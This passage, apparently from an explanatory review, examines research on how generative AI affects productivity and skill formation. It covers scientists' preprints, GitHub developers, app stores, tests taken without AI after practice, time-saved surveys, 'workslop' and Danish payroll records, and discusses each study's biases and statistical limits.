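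An invented scientist shows how much this could matter. She posts nothing in half of all months, one paper in 30% of them and two in 20%, or 0.7 a month on average, and AI doesn't change this at all. The detector picks up 10% of her abstracts:

| | Average papers per month |
|---|---|
| Months before the first detection | 0.64 |
| Month of the first detection | 1.56 |
| Later months | 0.70 |

Her average for the months before the first detection is below her true average because a month counts as "before" only if the detector flagged nothing in it, which is less likely in months with more papers. Over the six months starting with the first detection, she averages 0.84 papers a month, an apparent gain of 32%. If the detector flagged 30% of her abstracts, the apparent gain would be 67%.

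The bias in the real study is probably smaller than this, since part of its comparison period comes from before ChatGPT, when the detector should have found very little. Still, a purely mechanical effect can be about as large as the published ones. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that the adoption date may depend on productivity and that they haven't established cause and effect. The association was also positive with other detection methods and thresholds, but changing the threshold doesn't remove the bias, because any detector has more chances to flag someone in a busy month.

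Other errors could push the result either way. The detector can't tell which co-author used AI, and it misses people who edit the output heavily, so some of them are counted as non-adopters. Liang (2025) notes earlier concerns that detection tools treat non-native English writers differently. This matters because the largest gains appear in the groups least likely to be native speakers. Scientists who try new tools early may also have been about to publish more anyway.

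*Who is using AI to code?* (2026) also detected AI from the work itself, but found a much smaller effect. It looked for AI-written Python functions in more than 30 million commits by 160,097 programmers, and estimates that AI wrote 29% of such functions in the United States and that this raised programmers' quarterly output by 3.6%. Both figures can be right, since AI may affect coding and paper writing differently, but the contrast is a reason not to treat gains of 36% to 60% as typical.

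### When polished prose stops meaning much

More preprints help science only if they are worth reading. Kusumegi and colleagues measured the complexity of each abstract from the length of its sentences and words, and used later publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference as a rough measure of quality. More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of AI use, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 papers submitted to ICLR 2024, a large machine learning conference.

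Noy and Zhang had suspected something similar about well-written messages, which are a sign of effort only while they are hard to write. An editor who used to skim for careful prose now has to read the argument, and counts of preprints don't include that extra time.

Another possible explanation for the reversal is that complexity in AI-assisted abstracts largely reflects how much of the text the AI wrote. The result would then show that people who hand over more of the writing tend to have weaker papers, perhaps because they also put less work into the research. Either way, readers can no longer judge a paper by its style. Publication is also a slow measure, and many good papers from 2023 were still under review when the study stopped counting in June 2024.

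### Tracking developers from code to releases

A paper is a finished product, but researchers can count software output at many stages. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) counts it at six, following more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the website where many programmers store and share code. It studies three kinds of tool: autocomplete; interactive agents such as Claude Code, which edit files while the developer watches; and autonomous agents such as OpenAI's Codex, which take a whole task and return a pull request.

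Because these tools weren't assigned at random, the design has to account for developers who adopt one just as they get busy. The adoption dates come from Microsoft's subscription and usage records and from traces in public projects, such as the first pull request by an agent. Demirer and colleagues matched each adopter with a developer who never adopted the tool, had a similar number of commits and submitted a pull request on the same date one year earlier. Requiring a pull request from both ensures that both were busy at that point, which reduces the bias that affects the preprint study. Using the previous year avoids a control group full of people who use AI privately, but the estimate also includes the effect of anything else that changed for developers between the two years.

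They also ran the same analysis on tools without AI. Adopters of GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, had no lasting gain in commits. Adopters of Docker, which packages programs so that they run on any computer, settled at 23% more commits than before. On a generous estimate, the timing of adoption could therefore account for up to 23 percentage points of an AI tool's measured effect on commits. The estimated effect of autocomplete was a 36% rise in commits, compared with a 26% rise in pull requests in Cui and colleagues' randomised trials.

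### Eight times the code, a fifth more releases

The table shows the change 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A release is a packaged version of a program with its own version number.

| | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% |
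| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured |

Interactive agents appear to make developers more than eight times as productive when output is measured in lines of code. The gain is 65% in pull requests, which many company trials count, and 20% in releases. These figures cover the same tools over the same weeks, so most of the difference comes from the choice of outcome.

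MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* summarises the findings as up to 180% more coding activity, 50% more projects and 30% more releases, compared with developers without AI. Each figure is the sum of a row, for example 10% + 20% for releases. The autocomplete users adopted the tool in 2022 and the agent users in 2025, so no single group of developers achieved these totals.

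The percentages also describe the average developer's gain, not the growth in total output. If one person goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but their combined commits rise by only 11%. Among users of interactive agents, commits rose by 217% for the least active quarter and 62% for the most active. The figures aren't per hour either, because GitHub doesn't record how long people work. Developers who enjoy a new tool may spend more evenings on their projects.

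The effects also changed over time. Demirer and colleagues looked at people who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release, so a changing mix of adopters couldn't explain any later change. Their gains declined, levelled off for months, and then rose sharply when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The researchers think most of the rise came from better models rather than practice.

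### Why the gains shrink on the way

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a "weak link" model. At each stage, the output of the stage before has to be combined with human work, such as reviewing code or deciding what to release. If AI multiplies the output of one stage by *A* and the human work at the next stage stays the same, output there is multiplied by

[*θA*^*ρ* + (1 − *θ*)]^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1) ÷ *σ*

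*θ* is how strongly a stage depends on the input it receives, and *σ* is how easily more of that input can replace human work. The autocomplete results are best fit by *θ* = 0.75 and *σ* = 0.25, which makes *ρ* = −3. If the first stage produces 3.28 times as many lines of code, the formula predicts gains of 54%, 30%, 19%, 13% and 9% at the next five stages. The measured gains were 51%, 36%, 11%, 14% and 10%.

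With these values, even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only about 9%. Autocomplete would already have delivered nearly all the gain available from faster typing, so further gains would have to come from tools that help with the later stages. Agents help with those stages, which is why their pull requests rose by more than the model predicts from lines of code alone.

The fit is impressive for two numbers, but it doesn't prove that human review is the bottleneck. AI tends to write longer code, as Becker and colleagues also found, so part of the 741% may be padding that would never have led to more software. Releases also take time and rose gradually, so 30 weeks may be too short to capture the full increase. The releases row also covers a different group. A percentage change needs a starting point above zero, so the researchers dropped everyone who hadn't released anything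 in the weeks before adoption. For Claude Code, this leaves 2,800 of about 17,000 developers and excludes anyone who released their first program thanks to AI.

### More apps, about as many users

Demirer and colleagues then looked at app stores, where the data include work by newcomers. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome browser extensions more than doubled between 2023 and mid-2026, and a long decline in new apps on Google's Android store stopped and partly reversed. These before-and-after comparisons have no control group, but the timing fits the spread of coding agents.

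The number of new apps rose, but their total use didn't. Total ratings for each month's new iPhone apps in their first three months stayed roughly level between 2024 and 2025, as did Android downloads. Chrome downloads continued to fall. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than 10 ratings after three months grew from about 79% to 86%.

The extra apps may be worse, or people may only have time for so many apps, however good, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations. Ratings and downloads are also a crude guide to value, since an app that saves forty people an hour a day would barely register. The figures leave out software that companies write for their own use, which can be valuable without being downloaded from a store.

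## Tests of what people can do afterwards without AI

A count of pull requests or new apps measures what developers and their tools produce together, so it is weak evidence of how well the developers would work alone. Most of the experiments described so far have the same limitation, because the researchers stopped measuring when the task ended.

Measuring what people can do afterwards without AI takes a second stage. In the practice stage, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without AI. In the test stage, everyone does a new task without it. The control group has to take the test too, because people also learn by practising without AI, and researchers need the comparison to see which kind of practice teaches more. A test straight after practice measures what people learned in the session, and a test days or months later measures how much they retained.

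### How later speed changes today's saving

Suppose a trainee writes 20 reports during training and another 100 in the following months, when AI isn't available. Without AI, a report takes 60 minutes in training, and practice brings that down to 50. With AI, a training report takes 45 minutes, which saves five hours in all. The later speed then depends on how much the trainee learned:

| | Minutes per report in training | Minutes per report later | Total hours |
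|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without AI | 60 | 50 | 103 |
| Trained with AI, learned less | 45 | 55 | 107 |
| Trained with AI, learned as much | 45 | 50 | 98 |
| Trained with AI, learned more | 45 | 45 | 90 |

An experiment that stopped after training would report the same 25% time saving for all three trainees with AI. Over the whole period, one of them has lost more than three hours and another has gained more than thirteen. In general,

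net saving = (training tasks × minutes saved on each) − (later tasks without AI × extra minutes on each)

Here the five hours saved are lost if each later report takes more than three extra minutes. The loss counts only on tasks that people do without AI, so someone who always has the tool could learn less and still save time overall. But a person who has learned less may also miss more of the tool's mistakes, which the formula leaves out.

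Most of the experiments below report test scores rather than minutes, so their results don't fit directly into the formula, but they do show whether later performance improved or declined.

### Losses soon after the tool goes away

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (January 2026), Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned 52 software developers to do a learning task with or without AI, then tested all of them without it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports that developers who had used AI scored 17% lower on the test, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations, and didn't finish the learning task significantly faster.

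With 52 participants, the loss could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations. Those who delegated the work to the AI scored lowest.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three experiments with a total of 1,222 people recruited through Prolific. Participants solved fraction problems in two of the experiments and answered practice reading questions for the SAT, a US college entrance test, in the third. The AI group had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already supplied with each problem and its solution, so typing "answer?" was enough to get the correct answer. After 10 to 15 minutes the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone was given three more problems to solve without AI.

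| Result on the last three problems | Fractions, first experiment | Fractions, second experiment | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 305 | 585 | 168 |
| Solved, control group | 74% | 77% | 89% |
| Solved, AI group | 57% | 71% | 76% |
| Skipped, control group | 11% | 7% | 1% |
| Skipped, AI group | 20% | 10% | 8% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the loss. Liu and colleagues excluded people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems. This removed 26% of the control group but only 3% of the AI group, whose weaker members could pass by copying answers and so stayed in the comparison. The researchers acknowledge the problem, and in the second experiment they screened everyone with a short pretest before practice. The two groups then lost similar shares of people, and the gap in problems solved fell from 17 percentage points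 to 6, or about a fifth of a problem per person on the three-problem test. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

The reading experiment also screened people beforehand and still found a 13-point gap, so the loss seems real, at least for a few minutes. The cause is less clear. Liu and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that instant answers make unaided work feel slow and that people who never struggle don't find out what they can do. The control group had also just practised more problems by hand, and some people in the AI group may have been annoyed at losing a perfect helper. Pay didn't depend on correct answers, so annoyed participants could skip problems without losing money. At work, people usually have some reason to keep trying.

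Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, studied a different kind of loss, failing to understand one's own work. They asked 54 computing students to program a variant of noughts and crosses with tools built on GPT-4.1. They compared a coding agent that edited the students' files directly with a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so that students using it still had to write the program. The students then answered 12 questions about their own code without being able to look through it.

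Agent users wrote more accurate code and finished sooner, but they scored more than 0.8 SD lower on the questions. Everyone then had 20 minutes to add features with only the limited chatbot. The agent users did slightly better because they started from better code, but they did worse once Balepur and colleagues adjusted for the accuracy of that code.

The adjustment for code accuracy is hard to interpret. The agent produced good code for nearly everyone, whereas a chatbot user with equally good code was probably a strong programmer. The adjustment therefore compares ordinary agent users with the best chatbot users. The lower comprehension scores are firmer evidence because they don't depend on it.

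### Learning to write cover letters

AI can also leave people better at working alone. In *Coach not crutch* (2025, revised February 2026), Lira, Rogers and colleagues taught people five principles of professional writing, such as "less is more" and making a text easy to read. In the first of three experiments, 2,238 participants then rewrote a bad cover letter with an AI tool that instantly revised text according to the principles, rewrote it alone, or skipped the practice. Afterwards everyone rewrote a different letter without AI and with copying and pasting switched off.

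People who had practised with AI wrote better letters than those who had practised alone (by 0.38 SD) or not at all (by 0.47 SD). They had also spent less time practising than those who practised alone (3.7 minutes instead of 4.2) and made about a quarter as many keystrokes. A day later, 87% of all participants returned for another test without AI, and the AI group's advantage over people who had practised alone was just as large, at 0.41 SD.

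This matches the bottom row of the example, where people spend less time practising and do better work afterwards. But a day later, people who had practised alone did about as well as people who had not practised (a difference of 0.05 SD). Four minutes of rewriting without feedback had taught them little, so using AI couldn't displace much useful learning.

Lira and colleagues therefore tried a harder comparison with 2,997 people. Everyone drafted a letter alone and revised it the next day using the AI tool, Google Search or personal feedback from one of 49 professional editors with an average of 25 years' experience. On the test without help, the AI group scored 0.46 SD higher than the Google group and 0.20 SD higher than the group that had feedback from editors.

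Those scores measure how closely a letter followed the five principles, which the tool was designed to apply. An experienced editor may have cared about other things. When independent readers saw pairs of letters and chose the applicant they would rather interview, letters by the AI group and the editors' group did equally well, at 51% each. By that standard, the AI's instant feedback was about as useful as an expert's.

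In a further experiment, some participants only looked at a letter that the AI had revised. They improved as much as people who practised with the tool. This suggests that people learned mainly from seeing abstract advice applied in a good example, and that practising added little. A good example from a textbook might work too, although the AI can make one from the learner's own letter. The researchers had also asked 150 people to predict the results, and nearly two-thirds expected practising alone to teach more than practising with AI.

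### Patent lawyers after three months

These experiments lasted minutes or days, but most workers will use AI for years. In *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026) followed 133 patent lawyers at 11 US law firms for three months. Patent lawyers describe inventions and claim legal protection for them, which takes years to learn. Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* summarises the trial.

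*Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the paper, describes the trial's design. From May 2025 to February 2026, 90 lawyers had an unreleased drafting tool from Google, whose default chat model became Gemini 2.5 Pro during the trial. The other 43 worked without it. All of them drafted patents for invented products after about 10 days and again after about 90, and attorneys from another firm graded the drafts without knowing who had used AI. At the end, all the lawyers also corrected an error-filled patent draft without using AI. In such reviews, lawyers look for words like "must" and "essential", which can needlessly narrow what a patent protects.

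Drafts written with the tool were 0.34 SD better after 10 days and 0.38 SD better after 90, and lawyers with less than seven years' experience gained the most. On the correction task without AI, senior lawyers who had used the tool scored 0.45 SD higher than those who hadn't. Junior lawyers showed no average gain, though more of them got very high or very low scores. Autor told Lichtenberg (2026), in *The economist behind the 'China shock' says AI is a paradoxical 'skill-disequalizer'*, that AI equalises performance but not skill, because only people with a foundation could build on it.

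The sample is small for such a conclusion. Only 91 lawyers finished the correction task, about the same share of each group (69% with the tool and 67% without). Just 24 of them were juniors, and 7 of those were in the control group. When two groups of *n*₁ and *n*₂ people take the same test, the standard error of the difference between their averages is roughly

√(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂) SD

| | With the tool | Control group | Standard error |
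|---|---|---|---|
| Senior lawyers | 45 | 22 | 0.26 SD |
| Junior lawyers | 17 | 7 | 0.45 SD |

By this rough calculation, the interval for junior lawyers extends about 0.9 SD on either side of the estimate. The juniors could have gained or lost as much as the seniors gained, and the trial could still have shown no average change for them. If the juniors' measured effect was about zero, a gap this large between the two groups would appear about four times in ten even if the tool affected both equally. The estimate of the seniors' gain is also uncertain, though adjusting for differences between firms and lawyers could make it more precise.

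The test may also have favored the senior lawyers who used the tool, because an AI had generated the faulty draft and they had just spent three months reading and correcting AI text. Better reviewing is a valuable skill, but the lawyers with the tool did not have to write a patent alone at the end, so a decline in their drafting would have gone unnoticed.

Google supplied the tool, paid for the study and employed all of Autor's co-authors, and the law firms regularly write patents for Google. Blind grading limits how much these ties could have affected the scores, and the finding about junior lawyers does not reflect well on the tool.

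### Who learns with a chatbot

In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) ask which people learn most from a chatbot. They recruited 179 students at Texas A&M University, mostly engineering undergraduates, and told them to spend at least three hours a day for three days studying how language models work. One group could use only the free version of ChatGPT. The others could use textbooks, videos, classmates and anything else except language models. Everyone then took an exam in which they could use one page of notes.

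On average, the ChatGPT group did better. "AI interaction competence", the ability to write precise prompts, check the answers and keep refining them, predicted who gained, but university grades and earlier knowledge of the subject did not. Students with a lot of this competence gained far more than average, and students with little gained almost nothing or did worse.

This result is hard to generalise because the students used a language model to learn about language models, and the exams tested things like how prompts affect a model. Students who already used chatbots well could have had an advantage in both the studying and the exam. Students also rated their own competence in the initial survey, and confident students may differ in other ways. A trial in which ChatGPT users study tax law or chemistry would separate skill with the tool from knowledge of the subject.

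Anand and Idan also randomised some of the help that beginners in the ChatGPT group received. A map of the essential topics, in a suggested order, made their results more even. This is useful to employers, because handing out a list of topics is easier than teaching everyone to prompt well.

German apprentices seem to have learned from AI without any loss of understanding. *Task Expansion with Generative AI* (Brosch, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gave a random share of 673 final-year IT apprentices access to AI for tasks from their occupation. On tasks that went beyond their training, AI raised performance by 26 to 31 percentage points, and the apprentices understood the tasks no worse immediately afterwards. As in Texas, those who knew more about AI generally gained more.

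People can do a task with AI without having learned it. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave 573 BCG consultants data science tasks outside their expertise. Those randomly assigned to get ChatGPT and training in how to use it scored higher on all three tasks. The researchers found no evidence that this group was better afterwards at answering technical questions without ChatGPT. They compare the tool to an exoskeleton, which makes the wearer stronger only while it is on. This may be good enough for an employer if the consultants can still tell when the tool is wrong.

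### Why the results differ

Several of the losses appear where practice without AI would have taught something. In the fraction experiments, people who got a problem wrong saw the correct solution and could use it on the next one. Participants who let GPT-5 answer missed that practice. In the cover-letter experiments, practising without AI produced no measurable improvement, while AI gave people an example to learn from. This fits the finding that customer-support agents, whose assistant suggested replies modelled on those of top performers, were still faster when the assistant broke down.

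How people used the tool also seems to matter. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, the 61% of the AI group who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group's 77%. Balepur and colleagues also found lower comprehension among students who pasted the task into the prompt or automatically accepted the agent's edits.

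These comparisons can mislead, because people chose how to use the AI. The remaining 12% in Liu and colleagues' experiment said they hadn't used it, and they solved 89% of the final problems, far more than the control group. Having an AI without using it wouldn't improve anyone's fractions, so these people must have been more capable or more motivated. The same selection effect probably makes asking for answers look more harmful than it is. Pretest scores were similar across the groups, but the pretest had only three easy problems.

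Experiments that randomise the kind of help are more convincing. Liu and colleagues describe a trial by Bastani and colleagues in which high school students who practised maths with GPT-4 later did worse without it, while a version designed as a tutor partly prevented the harm. Timing can also matter. According to Midwest Frontier AI, a trial with about 100 law students at the University of Minnesota compared using Gemini 2.5 Pro from the outset with using it only as a final editor. Daniel Schwarcz, one of the researchers, says in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* that students who used it early did better later, even without it. Both groups had AI at some point, so the trial can't show whether either would have done better than students who never used it.

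The tests measure different abilities, too. Balepur and colleagues measured whether students recognised code that an agent wrote, which a student can fail to do despite knowing how to program. The cover-letter test only requires applying five rules to a new letter. Solving a fraction problem or fixing a flawed patent requires working out what to do, and an example of a good answer may help less with that.

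Timing and participants differ as well:

| Study | Participants | Test without AI | Result for the AI group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 software developers | After a learning task | Lower |
| Liu and colleagues | Online workers | Seconds after losing AI | Lower |
| Balepur and colleagues | 54 computing students | Right after programming | Lower understanding of their code |
| Lira and colleagues | Online participants | Same session and a day later | Higher |
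| Anand and Idan | 179 university students | After three days' study | Higher on average |
| Wiles and colleagues | 573 consultants | After the experiment | No detectable gain |
| Autor and colleagues | 91 patent lawyers | After three months with the tool | Higher for seniors, unclear for juniors |

The results from students and online workers apply least to people who have done a job for ten years. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that records of everyday AI use mostly cover skilled workers, while controlled learning studies mostly cover students and beginners. A skilled worker who delegates a familiar task already knows how to do it, but a beginner who delegates it may never learn. The same person can be both, as when an experienced programmer takes up an unfamiliar language. Most of these tests therefore measure whether people acquire a skill. Testing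 whether professionals lose a skill they already have would require following them for much longer.

Long delays between using AI and being tested without it are also rare. Liu and colleagues couldn't say whether the losses they found would last even a few hours, and the cover-letter gains were still present a day later. The patent trial covers three months, but its lawyers had access to the tool until the end, so it doesn't show how much of the senior lawyers' improvement in judgement would last through three months without the tool.

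## Surveys of time saved and payroll records

The experiments so far measure a task, a session or at most a few months of someone's work. To measure AI's effect on a whole working week, researchers have mostly asked workers how many hours it saves them, and a few have checked payroll records. The effects they find are much smaller than those in the experiments. Noy and Zhang's participants finished their texts in 40% less time. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed Danish workers in 11 occupations that suit chatbots, including accountants, teachers and software developers. Users reported saving an average of 2.8% of their working hours.

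### From 40% of a task to 3% of a week

Both figures can be right, because people spend only part of the week on work that suits AI and use AI for only some of it. The saving over a week is a product:

weekly saving = share of the week spent on suitable tasks × share of those tasks done with AI × time saved on each

The shares are fractions of the time the work would take without AI. Suppose someone with a 40-hour week spends 10 hours writing, uses a chatbot for 30% of that writing and finishes those texts in 40% less time. This saves 0.25 × 0.30 × 0.40 = 3% of the week, or 1.2 hours.

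| | Week spent on suitable tasks | Done with AI | Time saved on each | Saving over the week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The worker above | 25% | 30% | 40% | 3% (1.2 hours) |
| Better tool, same habits | 25% | 30% | 60% | 4.5% (1.8 hours) |
| Job with twice as much writing | 50% | 30% | 40% | 6% (2.4 hours) |
| Same tool for all the writing | 25% | 100% | 40% | 10% (4 hours) |

Using the chatbot more often would help this worker more than getting a better one. If they still used it for 30% of their writing, even a perfect tool that wrote instantly would save them only 3 hours a week.

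In the Danish survey, the typical chatbot user used one every third or fourth day and saved 6–7% of their hours on those days. Multiplying these averages gives about 2%, a little less than the reported 2.8%. This method gives too low a figure when the people who use AI most often also save the most each time, as was the case among workers whose employers encouraged them to use it.

Savings also varied widely between jobs. Marketing staff whose employers encouraged chatbots saved 6.8% of their hours, while teachers without that encouragement saved 0.6%. Humlum and Vestergaard point out that experimenters have mostly studied the occupations that gain most, such as customer support, marketing and programming. Teachers, accountants and financial advisers reported savings about half as large.

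Across the whole American workforce, the share of work hours assisted by generative AI rose from 4.1% to 6.3%, and the share of hours saved rose from 1.6% to 2.2%, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED Blog. If both shares have the same base, work that now takes 6.3 hours with AI would have taken 8.5 without it, a saving of 26%, compared with 28% at the start of the period. The total time saved therefore grew because people used AI for more of their work. The percentage saved on that work fell slightly even though the tools were improving, perhaps because people tried AI first on the tasks it suited best.

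### What workers report

In March 2026, 55% of American workers told the Census Bureau that they had used AI in their jobs for at least one of 11 kinds of task, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026). Of these, 30% hadn't used it in the past week. The survey asked the others how many more hours they would have needed to finish their work without it:

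| Answer | Share of people who had used AI that week |
|---|---|
| AI made the work take longer | 3% |
| No time saved | 10% |
| Less than 1 hour | 25% |
| 1 to 2 hours | 31% |
| 3 to 4 hours | 15% |
| More than 4 hours | 15% |

People who had used AI that week saved an average of about 2 hours, if each group is assigned the middle of its range, with six hours saved for the top group and one hour lost for the bottom group. They made up 0.55 × 0.70 = 38.5% of workers, so the average over all workers is about 0.8 hours, or 2% of a 40-hour week. This is close to the 2.2% in FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* for the first quarter of 2026.

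*AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger survey of 38,375 American adults, including 20,275 workers, conducted between June and August 2026. Of the workers, 55% didn't use AI regularly, while a third used it at least monthly and said it saved them an hour or more a week. The 9% who said they saved eight hours or more accounted for over half of the reported hours saved.

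These shares also imply a minimum average saving. If the 9% saved exactly eight hours each and the other 24% exactly one, the average over all workers would be 0.96 hours, or 2.4% of a 40-hour week. The true average must be higher, since many people will have saved more than the minimum for their group.

| Survey | Date | Who the average covers | Hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Late 2024 | Danish chatbot users in 11 occupations | 2.8% |
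| FRED | January–March 2026 | Employed Americans aged 18–64 | 2.2% |
| U.S. Census Bureau | March 2026 | American workers | About 2% (rough calculation) |
| Lazer and colleagues | June–August 2026 | American workers | At least 2.4% |

The averages are similar, but the surveys differ on the heaviest users. In the Census survey, about 6% of all workers said they saved more than four hours, whereas Lazer and colleagues found 9% saving at least eight. Some of the gap may be growth between March and the summer. Lazer and colleagues also surveyed people who had volunteered for online surveys. They weighted the sample to match the population by age, education and similar traits, but people who take online surveys may still use AI more than others with the same education.

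To save eight hours a week at a 40% saving per task, someone would have to use AI on work that used to take 20 hours. That is plausible for a programmer, but harder to imagine in most office jobs.

Because the heaviest users tend to earn more, the value of the saved time is even more concentrated than the hours themselves. When Lazer and colleagues valued each hour by household income, the top 10% of workers accounted for 68% of the total value. Among workers with a graduate degree, 59% saved at least an hour a week, compared with 20% of those who had finished only high school. Most of this gap exists because 74% of the graduate-degree group use AI, compared with 30% of the high school group. Among users, about 80% of those with graduate degrees and about 67% of those with high school diplomas saved that much time.

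Training seems to help, since 83% of users with formal employer training saved at least an hour, compared with 67% of other users. But part of that gap is probably a selection effect, because employers may train the staff whose work suits AI best.

### What the question about hours leaves out

The survey behind the FRED series asks people who used generative AI for their job how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without it. Their answers can't be checked against any record, and people can guess badly, as the developers in METR's first experiment did.

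Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, analysed a survey of 412 employees at JetBrains, which makes tools for programmers. Technical staff who had used one of the two main coding agents that week reported a median saving of 10 hours, and a quarter of the answers were 20 hours or more. The question asked only how much time the person's own tool had saved or cost them, so even an accurate answer leaves out other effects of AI use.

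Estimates of time saved omit mental effort, though saved hours are worth less to someone too tired to use them. Among the technical staff, 31% said that coding agents had made their work more mentally demanding, and 51% said less. One employee wrote, "I do more, but my brain gets much more tired". Answers about mental demand had almost no relationship with the hours that people reported saving (a correlation of 0.11).

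Another omission is the time people spend on their colleagues' AI output. Of those who answered, 55% had handled material from colleagues that they suspected was AI-generated, and it took them an average of 1.6 hours a week. That is much less than the median saving of 10 hours, but it falls within the one to two hours that was the most common answer in the Census survey. Team leads were more likely than others to have handled such material (73% against 50%), so a team's total saving depends partly on how much time its lead spends on it.

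Survey answers can also overstate the time saved when people would not have done the same work without AI. Many of the JetBrains staff described tasks that they would otherwise have put off or given to someone else, and one mentioned a problem that the team would never have attempted because it would have taken weeks. These are METR's "Cadillac tasks", and people who report weeks saved on one are counting time that nobody would have spent. People who used the agents only for coding reported a median saving of 3 hours, while those who also used them for two or more other purposes, such as research or planning, reported 10. Some of the extra 7 hours may come from such tasks.

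Token counts show who works through coding agents but are a very weak measure of how much gets done. Agarwal and colleagues followed 404 engineers for five weeks, counting the tokens that their agents processed and the commits they made. When an engineer used twice as many tokens as usual, they made only about 10% more commits. Among weeks with similar numbers of commits, heavy users went through 39 to 240 times as many tokens as light users.

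### Work passed to colleagues

Sending a colleague an unchecked AI draft saves the sender time but may take up the colleague's. About a fifth of the respondents (187 people) in *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026) described AI as shifting work to the reader in this way. One complained about colleagues who send documents with a note asking the recipient to verify the AI's work, "as if they're subcontracting the work to ME".

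BetterUp, a coaching company, and the Stanford Social Media Lab use "workslop" to mean AI-generated work that looks good but lacks substance. In September 2025 they surveyed 1,150 full-time American desk workers. According to BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it's costing millions*, 40% had received workslop in the previous month, and each incident took about two hours to deal with.

The two hours are the total time recipients spent dealing with bad work, and they would have spent much of it anyway. Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025) notes that employees were sending each other poor memos and slides long before AI. Alex Liebscher, a scientist at BetterUp, told the journalist Jacobs that recipients spent about 20 minutes more than they would have if the sender hadn't used AI. AI therefore added about a sixth of the two hours.

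The same correction applies to BetterUp's cost estimate of $186 a month per employee and $9 million a year for a company of 10,000. The two figures agree only if the $186 applies to the 40% who received workslop (4,000 × $186 × 12 ≈ $8.9 million), which makes the average over all employees about $74 a month. If the estimate counts the full two hours, about $1.5 million of the $9 million is due to AI.

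BetterUp has a commercial interest in the result because it sells coaching and uses the survey page to offer its platform as a way to get more from AI. That doesn't make the survey wrong, but the page features the two-hour figure and leaves out the 20-minute one.

Both numbers are also recipients' guesses, and the 20 minutes is for a document that the colleague never wrote. The recipients were guessing about work they had already judged to be bad. Nobody asked them how much time they saved when a colleague used AI to make a muddled email clear.

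An academic preprint, *Workslop*, surveyed 962 American desk workers and found that 38% had received such material and lost about 3.4 hours a month each to it. Averaged over all respondents, the loss is 1.3 hours a month, or about 0.75% of working time. If only a sixth of that is due to AI, the loss is about 0.1%. American workers say they save 2.2% of their hours, so their colleagues' lost time would cancel between about a twentieth and a third of the gain.

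In the preprint, 52.7% of workers admitted to sending workslop, more than the share who said they had received any. Some workslop presumably goes unnoticed or does no harm.

The number of readers matters as much as the quality of the draft. For one document,

net time saved = sender's saving − number of readers × extra minutes for each

If AI saves the sender of a document 30 minutes but adds 20 minutes to a reader's work, the two together save 10 minutes. If three people have to read the document, the group loses 30 minutes, but the sender would still truthfully report in a survey that AI had saved half an hour.

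### What Danish payroll records show

Payroll records don't depend on anyone's memory. The March 2026 version of *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) linked survey answers from about 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces to monthly records of their earnings, hours and occupations. The survey took place in late 2024, and the records run to December of that year, two years after ChatGPT came out.

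Workers who used chatbots earned more than similar non-users in the same occupation, by about 9% if their employers encouraged chatbot use and 4% otherwise. These gaps existed before ChatGPT came out, so they are a selection effect.

The researchers therefore used difference-in-differences, comparing how users' and non-users' pay changed after November 2022. They found no effect on earnings or recorded hours, with confidence intervals that rule out average effects larger than 2%. The result was the same for daily users, for people who reported saving more than an hour a day, and in each of the 11 occupations, though the estimates for single occupations are much less precise.

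They also compared workplaces that encouraged chatbot use, about 43% of them, with the rest, and found no difference in how total hours, wage bills or hiring changed. In Denmark, as in the United States, employment of young workers has fallen in several occupations that AI can help with, but it didn't fall faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbots. Young workers' share of jobs fell by 0.6 percentage points, and even the largest effect within the confidence interval would account for only about 0.14 points of that decline.

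Chatbot users' work changed more than their pay did. When asked what they did with the time they saved, with several answers allowed, 85% said they moved it to other tasks, about 30% spent more time on the task that AI had sped up, and fewer than 10% took more breaks. Chatbots also created new tasks for 17% of users at workplaces that promoted them, compared with 8% at workplaces that did nothing to promote them.

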